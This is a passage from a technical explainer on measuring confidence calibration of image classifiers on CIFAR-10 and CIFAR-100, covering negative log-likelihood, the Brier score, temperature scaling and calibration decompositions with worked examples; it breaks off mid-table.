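# Measuring Confidence Calibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: Negative Log-Likelihood, Expected Calibration Error, Brier Score and AUC

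## Classifier confidence and the CIFAR test sets

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. A neural network classifier gives every class a probability and predicts the class with the highest probability. That highest probability is its confidence. Confidence calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often its predictions are correct.

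Agreement between confidence and accuracy matters when people or systems act on the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017), which drew wide attention to overconfidence in deep networks, gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detection network has low confidence, and an automated diagnosis with low confidence should go to a doctor.

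Researchers test classifiers' predicted probabilities mostly on two small image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and usually report some or all of four metrics. Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score evaluate the probabilities against the true labels. Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUC, as used here, measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. These metrics can rank two classifiers differently.

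### The two datasets

The images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a larger collection. Groups at MIT and New York University built it by entering the concrete nouns of WordNet, a lexical database, into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. The search words were unreliable labels. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how Krizhevsky and his colleagues paid people by the hour to label a subset, so that nobody had a reason to rush, and then checked every label themselves. CIFAR stands for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work.

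CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 also contains 60,000 images, but in 100 classes of 600 each. They form 20 groups of five related classes, such as the reptiles (crocodile, dinosaur, lizard, snake and turtle). CIFAR-100 is harder to classify because many of its classes resemble one another and each has a tenth as many training images. The two datasets share no classes (CIFAR-10's "truck" excludes pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100), so images from one can be used as out-of-distribution inputs for a classifier trained on the other.

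Each dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all public. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's official download page, lists exactly 1,000 test images per class for CIFAR-10 and 100 per class for CIFAR-100. Neither dataset has an official validation set, so researchers who need one usually take it from the training images. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained on 45,000 images, held out 5,000 and tested on 10,000.

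Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, attribute the popularity of the CIFAR datasets to their low resolution and manageable size, which make training fast. Speed matters even more in uncertainty research, where some methods train the same network many times. An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs, and a careful comparison repeats everything with several random seeds. Researchers now also use CIFAR out of habit, and a new method that skips it is hard to compare with older ones. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, list among the usual benchmarks a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, and tests that mix CIFAR-10 images with house numbers from another dataset.

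### What 10,000 test images can show

Early convolutional networks had an 18% error rate on CIFAR-10, or 11% when also trained on altered copies of the images. Ordinary networks now do far better. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, report 94.1% accuracy for one ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, after fairly short training. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) reports 94.7% to 95.2% for single networks of the same kind trained for longer, and 96.0% for an ensemble. Error rates are higher on CIFAR-100, where Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, start from ResNet-50 networks with a test error of 20.78%.

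A network with 95% accuracy gets 500 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and one with 96% accuracy gets 400 wrong, so any claim about a network's confidence on wrong answers rests on a few hundred images. Accuracy also has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of images. At 95% accuracy this is 0.22 percentage points, so two networks at 95.0% and 95.2%, a difference of 20 images, are less than one standard error apart. On CIFAR-100, at about 79% accuracy, the standard error is 0.41 points. For a single CIFAR-100 class, which has 100 test images, it is around 4 points, so claims about individual classes are unreliable.

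High accuracy also leaves little spread in the confidences. A calibrated classifier with 95% accuracy has an average confidence of 0.95, so at most 1,000 of the 10,000 test images can have a confidence of 0.5 or lower. In practice, most confidences are close to 1 and few fall in the middle of the scale.

Some labels in the CIFAR test sets are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious test images and showed each one to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this criterion, they found 54 errors in the CIFAR-10 test set (0.54%) and 585 in the CIFAR-100 test set (5.85%). The 54 CIFAR-10 errors are a sizable number compared with the 400 mistakes a strong ensemble makes on the 10,000 test images. When a label is wrong,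 a correct answer given with high confidence is counted as a confident mistake.

Near-copies of training images in the test sets have the opposite effect and lower the measured error. Barz and Denzler found that 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 have a duplicate or a very similar image in the training set. A 110-layer ResNet had error rates of 0% and 2.9% on those images, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets. When Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new images, the average error of six common architectures rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but the ranking of the architectures hardly changed. For accuracy at least, rankings of methods on CIFAR are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

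### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes. For K classes with logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K)).

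The class probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and so also the largest logit. The confidence is the probability of the predicted class.

Suppose a toy classifier with three classes outputs logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 63.0, gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier therefore predicts "cat" with confidence 0.867. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Cat's logit is 2 higher than dog's, so cat is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

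The softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1, but this does not ensure that classes given a probability of 0.867 are correct 86.7% of the time. We have to measure how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise for every other value. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

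P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A classifier is calibrated if, for every p, the share of correct predictions among images with confidence p is p. This condition is called top-label calibration because it covers only the predicted class, and stricter versions also cover the probabilities of the other classes. A finite test set cannot verify top-label calibration exactly. Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two images have the same value, and a single prediction can only be right or wrong. Every published calibration figure is therefore an estimate.

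Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier that ignores the picture, gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.10 and always answers "cat" is perfectly calibrated, because exactly a tenth of the test images are cats, but it is useless as a classifier. A network that gives every image a confidence of 0.99 and gets 95% of them right is accurate but miscalibrated.

Calibration also differs from ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a network has 95% accuracy, with confidence 0.60 on all its right answers and 0.50 on all its wrong ones. A cut-off at 0.55 would separate the two groups perfectly. Yet the confidences are poorly calibrated, because the answers at 0.60 are always right and those at 0.50 are always wrong.

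### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for miscalibration leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its logits. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + ... + exp(z_K / T)).

With T = 1 nothing changes. For the toy classifier with logits 4, 2 and 0, other temperatures give the following.

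| T | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

A temperature T above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and brings the probabilities closer together. As T grows without limit, each probability approaches 1/K. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps, and as T approaches 0 the confidence approaches 1. An overconfident network therefore needs a T above 1, and an underconfident one needs a T below 1. The fitted temperatures for the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* lie between 1.33 and 1.39. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an average fitted temperature of 0.62 for underconfident networks that classify brain scans.

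Dividing all of an image's logits by the same positive number preserves their order, and so does the softmax, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. More elaborate corrections can change the predicted class. In Zhan and Shen's experiments, histogram binning, which replaces probabilities with the frequencies observed in groups of similar predictions, raised the CIFAR-100 test error from 20.78% to 22.22%. Dividing the logits can still change the order of different images when they are sorted by confidence.

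To fit T, researchers train the network, freeze its weights, run it on held-out images and record the logits. They then search for the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class) on those images. The search takes a fraction of a second, and they apply the same T to every test image.

The temperature T should not be fitted on the training images. By the end of training a network often classifies nearly all of them correctly, so very high confidence is justified there and fitting T there would barely soften its predictions. The same network misclassifies 5% or 20% of new images. Fitting T with the test labels would make the test result look better than it is. T is therefore fitted on 5,000 held-out images. Other methods could have used these images for training, which complicates a fair comparison.

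Temperature scaling fits only one number, which is hard to overfit to 5,000 validation images. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset for each class. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling has 10,100 numbers to fit, and it left the networks worse calibrated than before.

### The methods under comparison

The baseline is a single network, trained once, with its softmax probabilities used unchanged. Temperature scaling adjusts that network after training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training; dropout sampling, also known as Monte Carlo dropout, continues this at test time and averages the probabilities over several passes. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, commonly five, trained independently from different random starting weights. Approximate Bayesian networks replace the single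 set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, such as a Gaussian centred on the trained values, and average the predictions over it.

Most of these methods change the predicted classes as well as the confidences. Zamyatin and colleagues measured 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the single network, 93.6% for dropout sampling and 95.2% for the deep ensemble. If the ensemble's probabilities score better, that may be partly because it makes fewer mistakes. Holding the predicted classes fixed helps show how a metric responds to confidence alone.

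### Two models on ten images

Suppose two models, A and B, classify the same ten CIFAR-10 images. Both get the same eight right and the same two wrong, so each has 80% accuracy. Model A has a confidence of 0.80 on all ten images. Model B has a confidence of 0.99 on the eight it gets right and 0.90 on the two it gets wrong. Each model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes.

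| Images | Model | Confidence | Probability of each other class | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right | A | 0.80 | 0.0222 | 0.80 |
| 8 right | B | 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.99 |
| 2 wrong | A | 0.80 | 0.0222 | 0.0222 |
| 2 wrong | B | 0.90 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |

Ten images are far too few to judge a real classifier, but they are few enough to work out every metric by hand.

Which model is better depends on how the confidences are used. Someone who can have a person check two of the ten images would want B, because its two lowest confidences are on exactly the two mistakes. A gives all ten images the same confidence, so the checker would have to pick at random. Someone who takes the probabilities at face value, for instance to estimate the expected harm from errors, has reason to prefer A. Its confidence of 0.80 matches its eight right answers in ten, whereas B gives 0.90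 to two answers that are both wrong.

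## Negative log-likelihood

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores a classifier by the probability it gave to the right answer. If r_i is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class of test image i, that image costs −ln r_i, and the NLL is the average cost over the n test images:

NLL = −(ln r_1 + ln r_2 + ... + ln r_n) / n.

Lower NLL is better. The loss on an example is 0 if the classifier gives the true class a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, 2.30 if it gives 0.1 and 4.61 if it gives 0.01. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has an NLL of ln 10 = 2.303 on CIFAR-10 and ln 100 = 4.605 on CIFAR-100, whatever the labels are. A classifier with a higher NLL than that is worse, by this measure, than one that ignores the image and gives every class the same probability.

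A stricter reference point is a classifier whose confidence on every image equals its overall accuracy. With 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it assigns 0.941 to its predicted class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, which gives an NLL of 0.354. The single ResNet-18 that Zamyatin and colleagues trained has the same accuracy but an NLL of 0.237, so its probabilities carry information about which images are hard.

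### Conventions

Negative log-likelihood is commonly called cross-entropy or log loss in machine learning. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also lists the names ignorance, logarithmic score and predictive deviance.

Formulas differ as well. Guo and colleagues define NLL as a sum over the test images but report averages. Their 110-layer ResNet has an NLL of 0.3285 on CIFAR-10, where a sum over 10,000 images would be 3,285. (The table's caption also has a stray percent sign.) *JUCAL* (2026) defines NLL as an average. The multi-class formula in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* also divides by the number of classes, which would turn 0.237 on CIFAR-10 into 0.0237. Some papers multiply the average by 10 or 100 to save decimals. An NLL of 2.37 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is almost certainly 0.237 times 10, because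 2.37 would be worse than a uniform guess.

### Models A and B

For models A and B on the ten images, the NLL comes from these terms:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each right answer | −ln 0.80 = 0.223 | −ln 0.99 = 0.010 |
| Cost of each wrong answer | −ln 0.0222 = 3.807 | −ln 0.0111 = 4.500 |
| Total for 8 right answers | 1.785 | 0.080 |
| Total for 2 wrong answers | 7.613 | 9.000 |
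| NLL (total divided by 10) | 0.940 | 0.908 |

B has the lower NLL, so it is the better model by this metric. Its summed NLL is 1.386 higher than A's on the two mistakes but 1.705 lower on the eight correct predictions. The margin is small enough that A would have the lower NLL if B's confidence on its two mistakes were above about 0.915 instead of 0.90.

NLL depends only on the probability assigned to the true class. Suppose A had put 0.15 of its leftover 0.20 on the true class for each of the two images it got wrong. Its predicted classes and confidences would not change, but the loss on each of those images would be 1.897 and the NLL would fall from 0.940 to 0.558. The NLL would be the same however A divided the remaining 0.05 among the other eight classes.

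### Why honest probabilities score best

NLL is strictly proper, meaning that a model gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition.

Some plausible scores do not reward a classifier for reporting the true probabilities. Suppose a blurry picture is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, and the loss is 1 − r, where r is the probability given to the true class. A classifier that reports probability p for cat and 1 − p for dog has an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so it does best by reporting that the picture is certainly a cat. The error rate has a milder defect. Reporting 0.51 or 0.99 for cat gives the same expected error as reporting the true 0.7, so the error rate gives no reason to prefer 0.7.

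For NLL, let q_k be the true probability of class k for a given image and p_k the reported one. The expected cost is

−Σ q_k ln p_k = −Σ q_k ln q_k + Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k).

The right-hand side is the left-hand side with Σ q_k ln q_k added and subtracted. The first term is the entropy of the true probabilities, which measures the uncertainty in the label itself. No classifier can reduce it, because it does not depend on the reported p. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true to the reported probabilities, which is the extra loss from reporting probabilities that differ from the true ones.

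It remains to show that the KL divergence is never negative, and zero only when p equals q. For every positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p_k / q_k and summing over the classes with q_k > 0 gives

−KL = Σ q_k ln(p_k / q_k) ≤ Σ (p_k − q_k) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

Equality requires p_k = q_k for each of these classes. Their probabilities then sum to 1, so every other class has probability zero. The expected NLL therefore has a unique minimum at p = q.

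For the blurry picture, reporting the true probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" gives an average loss of 0.611, which is the entropy. Reporting 0.9 and 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.765, and the difference of 0.154 is the KL divergence. The true probabilities are guaranteed to give the lowest loss only on average. If the picture's label happens to be "cat", the loss is 0.105 for the exaggerated report and 0.357 for the true probabilities. Over many such images, the exaggerated report's higher loss on those labelled "dog" more than offsets this advantage.

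### No upper limit

An image's loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of its true class approaches zero. If that probability is 0.000001, the loss is 13.8. In an average over 10,000 test images, one such image adds 0.0014 to the NLL, and a hundred add 0.138.

*ADS-C* (2026) reports that for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the median top probability exceeds 0.99999, with about 0.0000008 left for the other nine classes combined. A wrong answer given with that confidence would have a negative log-likelihood of at least 14. Wrong answers usually come with lower confidence than right ones, though, and in the same network 2.4% of the inputs had a top logit less than 1 above the runner-up.

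Recent NLL values on CIFAR-10 give the 0.138 its scale.

| Source | Classifier | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Single ResNet-18 | 94.1% | 0.237 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Dropout sampling | 93.6% | 0.210 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 |
| Berta and colleagues | ResNet-18, temperature-scaled | 95.1% | 0.154 |
| Berta and colleagues | Wide ResNet, temperature-scaled | 96.3% | 0.120 |

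A hundred images, 1% of the test set, could thus contribute almost as much as the whole NLL of a deep ensemble, and more than the gap of 0.085 between the ensemble and the single network. The single network's 590 errors cannot have contributed more than 4.0 each on average, since 590 × 4.0 equals its entire NLL summed over the test set. For most of these errors, it must have given the correct class a probability far above one in a million. On CIFAR-100 the values are several times higher. Berta and colleagues report 0.771 for the Wide ResNet, and *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports 0.800 for a deep ensemble of ResNet-18 networks.

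Because NLL has no upper limit, a fairly accurate network can also score worse than a uniform guess. Zamyatin and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest level of artificial corruption. The single network classified 55.8% of them correctly, but its NLL was 2.545, above the 2.303 of a uniform guess. The ensemble had 57.5% accuracy and an NLL of 1.682.

The NLL is infinite if the true class has a predicted probability of exactly zero. Softmax outputs are always positive, but some corrections applied after training can produce zeros, such as isotonic regression, which replaces probabilities by a fitted step function. Berta and colleagues avoid this by mixing in the uniform distribution with weight 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of held-out images. With 5,000 held-out images and ten classes, every probability is at least about 0.00002, so the NLL of a single image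 is at most about 10.8.

### NLL overfitting

Guo and colleagues observed that a network can become more accurate while its test NLL gets worse. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a technique that skips randomly chosen layers during training. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), they cut the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, to a tenth. Test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. The NLL then rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues described this as overfitting to NLL without overfitting to the error rate.

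This happens because the network is trained to minimize NLL. Once it classifies a training image correctly, the error on that image is zero, but the NLL stays above zero as long as the true class has a probability below 1. The easiest way to lower it further is to scale up all the logits. With the earlier toy logits of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and frog, doubling the logits raises the cat's probability from 0.867 to 0.982. If the image is a cat, its NLL falls from 0.143 to 0.018, a drop of 0.124 before rounding. If it is a dog, its NLL rises from 2.14 to 4.02, an increase of 1.876. Doubling therefore lowers the average NLL only if the network misclassifies fewer than about 6% of such images. Larger logits always lower the NLL on training images that the network already classifies correctly, but they soon stop lowering the average on new images, because some of those are misclassified.

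*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes linear classifiers trained on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. It proves that under gradient descent the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, while their direction converges to that of the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. If that boundary misclassifies even one validation image, the validation loss also grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer, but an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and its validation error from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

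In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) found that the rise in a ResNet-50's test NLL on CIFAR-10 came entirely from misclassified images. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, the average NLL of correctly classified test images kept falling. The network was becoming more confident in both its correct and incorrect predictions.

Soudry and colleagues conclude that validation loss can rise simply because the weights grow, without the model getting worse, and they advise monitoring validation error instead. This is sound advice when only the predicted class matters, but a rising loss is a problem for anyone who uses the probabilities, at least until a correction such as temperature scaling shrinks the logits. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the test NLL of a stochastic-depth ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 1.116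 to 0.861.

Later work supports the finding. For logistic regression with more parameters than training examples, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent stopped at the right moment approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. If it runs to convergence, its expected loss is unbounded and its calibration error does not vanish. The right moment depends on the unknown true parameters, so the theorem does not give a usable stopping rule. In *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026), networks trained with cross-entropy reached their best validation loss early in training, and the loss then rose. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, reported an extreme case, a small CIFAR-10 network trained with Muon (a recent optimisation method) that was almost perfectly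 calibrated on its training images but severely overconfident on test images.

The strength of the effect depends on the training recipe. Berta and colleagues left out weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to show the effect clearly, and found that the learning-rate schedule also matters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes much of the difference between image classifiers and language models to training habits. Language model developers stop training before the test loss rises, whereas people who train image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue.

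Stopping at the lowest validation NLL can end training while the network is still learning to tell the classes apart. Berta and colleagues instead chose the epoch with the lowest validation NLL after temperature scaling. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this gave a test NLL of 0.983, compared with 1.015 when they chose the epoch by the raw validation NLL and applied temperature scaling afterwards. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.154 and 0.161, and their method raised accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) also recommends tracking the temperature-scaled loss.

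### NLL as the main metric

The best argument for NLL is that it is strictly proper, meaning that reporting anything other than the true probabilities makes its expected value worse. It also needs no bins or other settings, so two groups with the same predictions will get the same number. Because NLL is an average of per-image losses, the ordinary formula for a standard error applies, and comparing two classifiers image by image is simple. Most classifiers minimise NLL in training, and temperature scaling minimises it on held-out images, so reporting NLL evaluates them on the quantity they were optimised for.

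The main objection to NLL is that it combines accuracy and calibration in one number. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* reports three ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 that illustrate the problem. A single network has 94.0% accuracy, an expected calibration error of 3.5% and an NLL of 0.238. FiLM-Ensemble, which makes several predictions with one largely shared set of weights, has almost the same accuracy (94.1%), but its calibration error is 0.7% and its NLL is 0.180. A deep ensemble has about the same calibration error as FiLM-Ensemble (0.8%) but 95.1% accuracy, and its NLL is 0.156. The NLL values alone do not show that the first improvement comes mostly from better calibration and the second from better classification.

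Small calibration errors also hardly affect NLL, since the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. Stating a confidence of 0.815 where 0.8 would be right adds only about 0.0007 to NLL. On CIFAR-100 in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), an approximate Bayesian method had less than half the calibration error of a temperature-scaled network (0.013 against 0.028), but its NLL was only 1% lower (0.951 against 0.960). The two metrics can also move in opposite directions. In an ImageNet experiment in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), a small network sets the temperature for each image, and further training of this network lowered NLL by 15% but raised the calibration error by 8%.

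A few confident errors can also dominate the average. If the hundred errors at 13.8 were the only contribution to the loss, the NLL would be 0.138 with a standard error of 0.014, a tenth of its value, because another random test set might contain 90 or 110 of them. Heavy penalties for such errors may suit a user who acts on the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, however, some correct predictions are also penalized because the test labels are wrong. If a network gave a probability of 0.000001 to the listed label on each of the 54 test images that Northcutt and colleagues found to be mislabelled, those images would add 0.075 to its NLL, about half the total for a deep ensemble.

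## Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between a classifier's probabilities and the true label. The label takes the form of a one-hot vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. If p_ik is the probability of class k for image i and y_ik is the matching entry of the one-hot vector, the score over n images is

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)².

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to judge weather forecasts. Lower scores are better. The score for an image is 0 if the classifier gives the true class a probability of 1. It is 2 if the classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 1, because that class and the true class each contribute 1. A uniform guess over K classes scores 1 − 1/K for any label, which is 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100.

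A classifier with 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a Brier score of 0.095 if it makes every prediction with a confidence of 0.951 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes. The ResNet-18 networks that Berta and colleagues trained to the same accuracy scored about 0.074 after temperature scaling.

### Summed or divided by the number of classes

The formula above sums over the classes, as does the definition in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023). *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* also divides the sum by the number of classes, which makes the score 10 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and 100 times smaller on CIFAR-100. A uniform guess then scores 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0099 on CIFAR-100, so it looks far better on the harder dataset.

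Comparing a reported Brier score with the error rate usually shows whether the squared errors were only summed over the classes or also divided by the number of classes. On a misclassified image, the predicted class has at least as much probability as the true class. If the true class has probability r, the summed score for that image is therefore at least (1 − r)² + r², which is never below 0.5, so the summed Brier score over a test set is at least half the error rate. A network with a 5% error rate must have a summed score of at least 0.025, so a reported value of 0.007 comes from the divided form.

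The Brier score has a third form for forecasts of a single yes-or-no event, the squared difference between the predicted probability of "yes" and the outcome (1 or 0). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is half the summed score for two classes.

### Comparison with negative log-likelihood

Like NLL, the Brier score is strictly proper, but it has an upper limit, which NLL lacks. The 54 mislabelled CIFAR-10 test images add 0.075 to a network's NLL if it gives their listed labels a probability of one in a million, but they can add at most 0.011 to its Brier score. The Brier score also stays finite when a correction produces probabilities of exactly zero.

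The Brier score depends on how the model distributes the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Suppose it gives the true class 0.5. If it gives the other 0.5 to a single wrong class, the image's Brier score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If it splits the other 0.5 equally among nine wrong classes, the score is 0.278. The NLL is 0.693 in both cases.

For models A and B on the ten images, the summed Brier score comes from these terms:

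| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each right answer | 0.0444 | 0.0001 |
| Cost of each wrong answer | 1.6000 | 1.7889 |
| Total for 8 right answers | 0.3556 | 0.0009 |
| Total for 2 wrong answers | 3.2000 | 3.5778 |
| Brier score (total divided by 10) | 0.3556 | 0.3579 |

A has a slightly lower Brier score than B, but B has the lower NLL (0.908 against 0.940). Under both metrics, B's penalty is larger than A's on mistakes and smaller on right answers. There are four right answers for each mistake, so B has the better average score only if its extra penalty on a mistake is less than 4 times its reduction on a right answer. For NLL, B's penalty is 0.693 higher on each mistake and 0.213 lower on each right answer, a ratio of 3.3. For the Brier score, the differences are 0.189 and 0.044, a ratio of 4.3.

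On a mistake, B gives the true class half the probability that A does (0.0111 instead of 0.0222), which raises the NLL by ln 2 = 0.693 but the squared distance by only 0.022. B's Brier score on a mistake is higher mainly because B gives the wrong class it predicts a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.80, which adds 0.17. The two metrics rank A and B differently when B's confidence on its mistakes is between about 0.894 and 0.915. Below that range B is better by both metrics, and above it A is.

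As confidence in a wrong prediction approaches 1, the NLL penalty grows much faster than the Brier penalty. Raising B's confidence on its mistakes from 0.90 to 0.999999 would increase the penalty for each from 1.79 to 2.00 in the Brier score, but from 4.5 to 16.0 in NLL.

The Brier score is lenient towards forecasts that assign zero probability to a possible event. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) discusses an event with a true probability of 0.1. In the binary form, a forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.100, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 0.25. The forecast of 0 would have an infinite expected NLL. The expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, whatever the true probability is.

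### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into three parts. The split is easiest to follow when the forecast is the classifier's confidence that its predicted class is right. The Brier score is then the average of (c − o)², where c is the confidence and o is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Group the test images by confidence, so that group j has n_j images, all with confidence c_j, and a share a_j of them are right. The average squared error within the group is

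a_j(1 − c_j)² + (1 − a_j)c_j² = (c_j − a_j)² + a_j(1 − a_j).

Averaging over the groups gives

score = Σ (n_j/n)(c_j − a_j)² + Σ (n_j/n) a_j(1 − a_j).

The sum containing (c_j − a_j)² is the reliability term, or calibration error. Lower values are better despite the name, and the term is zero when every group's accuracy equals its confidence. The sum containing a_j(1 − a_j) is the refinement term, which is low when each group's predictions are almost all right or almost all wrong.

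Murphy's version splits the refinement further. With a as the overall accuracy,

Σ (n_j/n) a_j(1 − a_j) = a(1 − a) − Σ (n_j/n)(a_j − a)².

The uncertainty, a(1 − a), is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy a. The sum subtracted from it, the resolution, measures how much the groups' accuracies vary around a.

The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if all images in a group have the same confidence. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the formula with bins and each bin's average prediction. This formula ignores any variation in the predictions inside a bin.

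The confidences fall naturally into one group for model A, at 0.80, and two groups for model B, at 0.99 and 0.90.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the confidence | 0.1600 | 0.1621 |
| Calibration error (reliability) | 0 | 0.1621 |
| Refinement | 0.1600 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.1600 |

The two models have almost the same score, but A's error is all refinement error and B's is all calibration error. Replacing B's confidence of 0.99 with 1 and 0.90 with 0 would reduce its squared error to zero. Recalibration can't improve A's score, because A assigns the same confidence, 0.80, to all ten images. Any function of that confidence would also give all ten the same value, and 0.80 is already the best one.

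On real data, the rule for B would have to come from held-out images, not from the test labels. Replacing 0.90 with 0 also marks only the predicted class as wrong and doesn't identify the right one among the other nine. Temperature scaling cannot fully correct B, because it never lowers the predicted class's probability below that of a uniform guess. At the best temperature for this score, about 1.77, B's confidences become 0.84 and 0.57, and its squared error falls to 0.086, roughly half its original value.

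### The general decomposition

The same split works for any strictly proper score and any number of classes, as Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed. Let p be the probability vector that a classifier outputs, and let C be the vector of true class frequencies among all images that receive exactly this p. Write s(p, C) for the expected score of reporting p when the labels follow C. Then

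s(p, C) = [s(p, C) − s(C, C)] + s(C, C).

The difference in brackets is never negative, because a proper score is best on average when the report equals the true frequencies. It is the penalty for reporting p instead of C. The remaining part, s(C, C), is the score that the true frequencies themselves would get. Averaging over all predictions gives

expected score = calibration error + refinement.

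For the two scores in this report, the parts are as follows.

| | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
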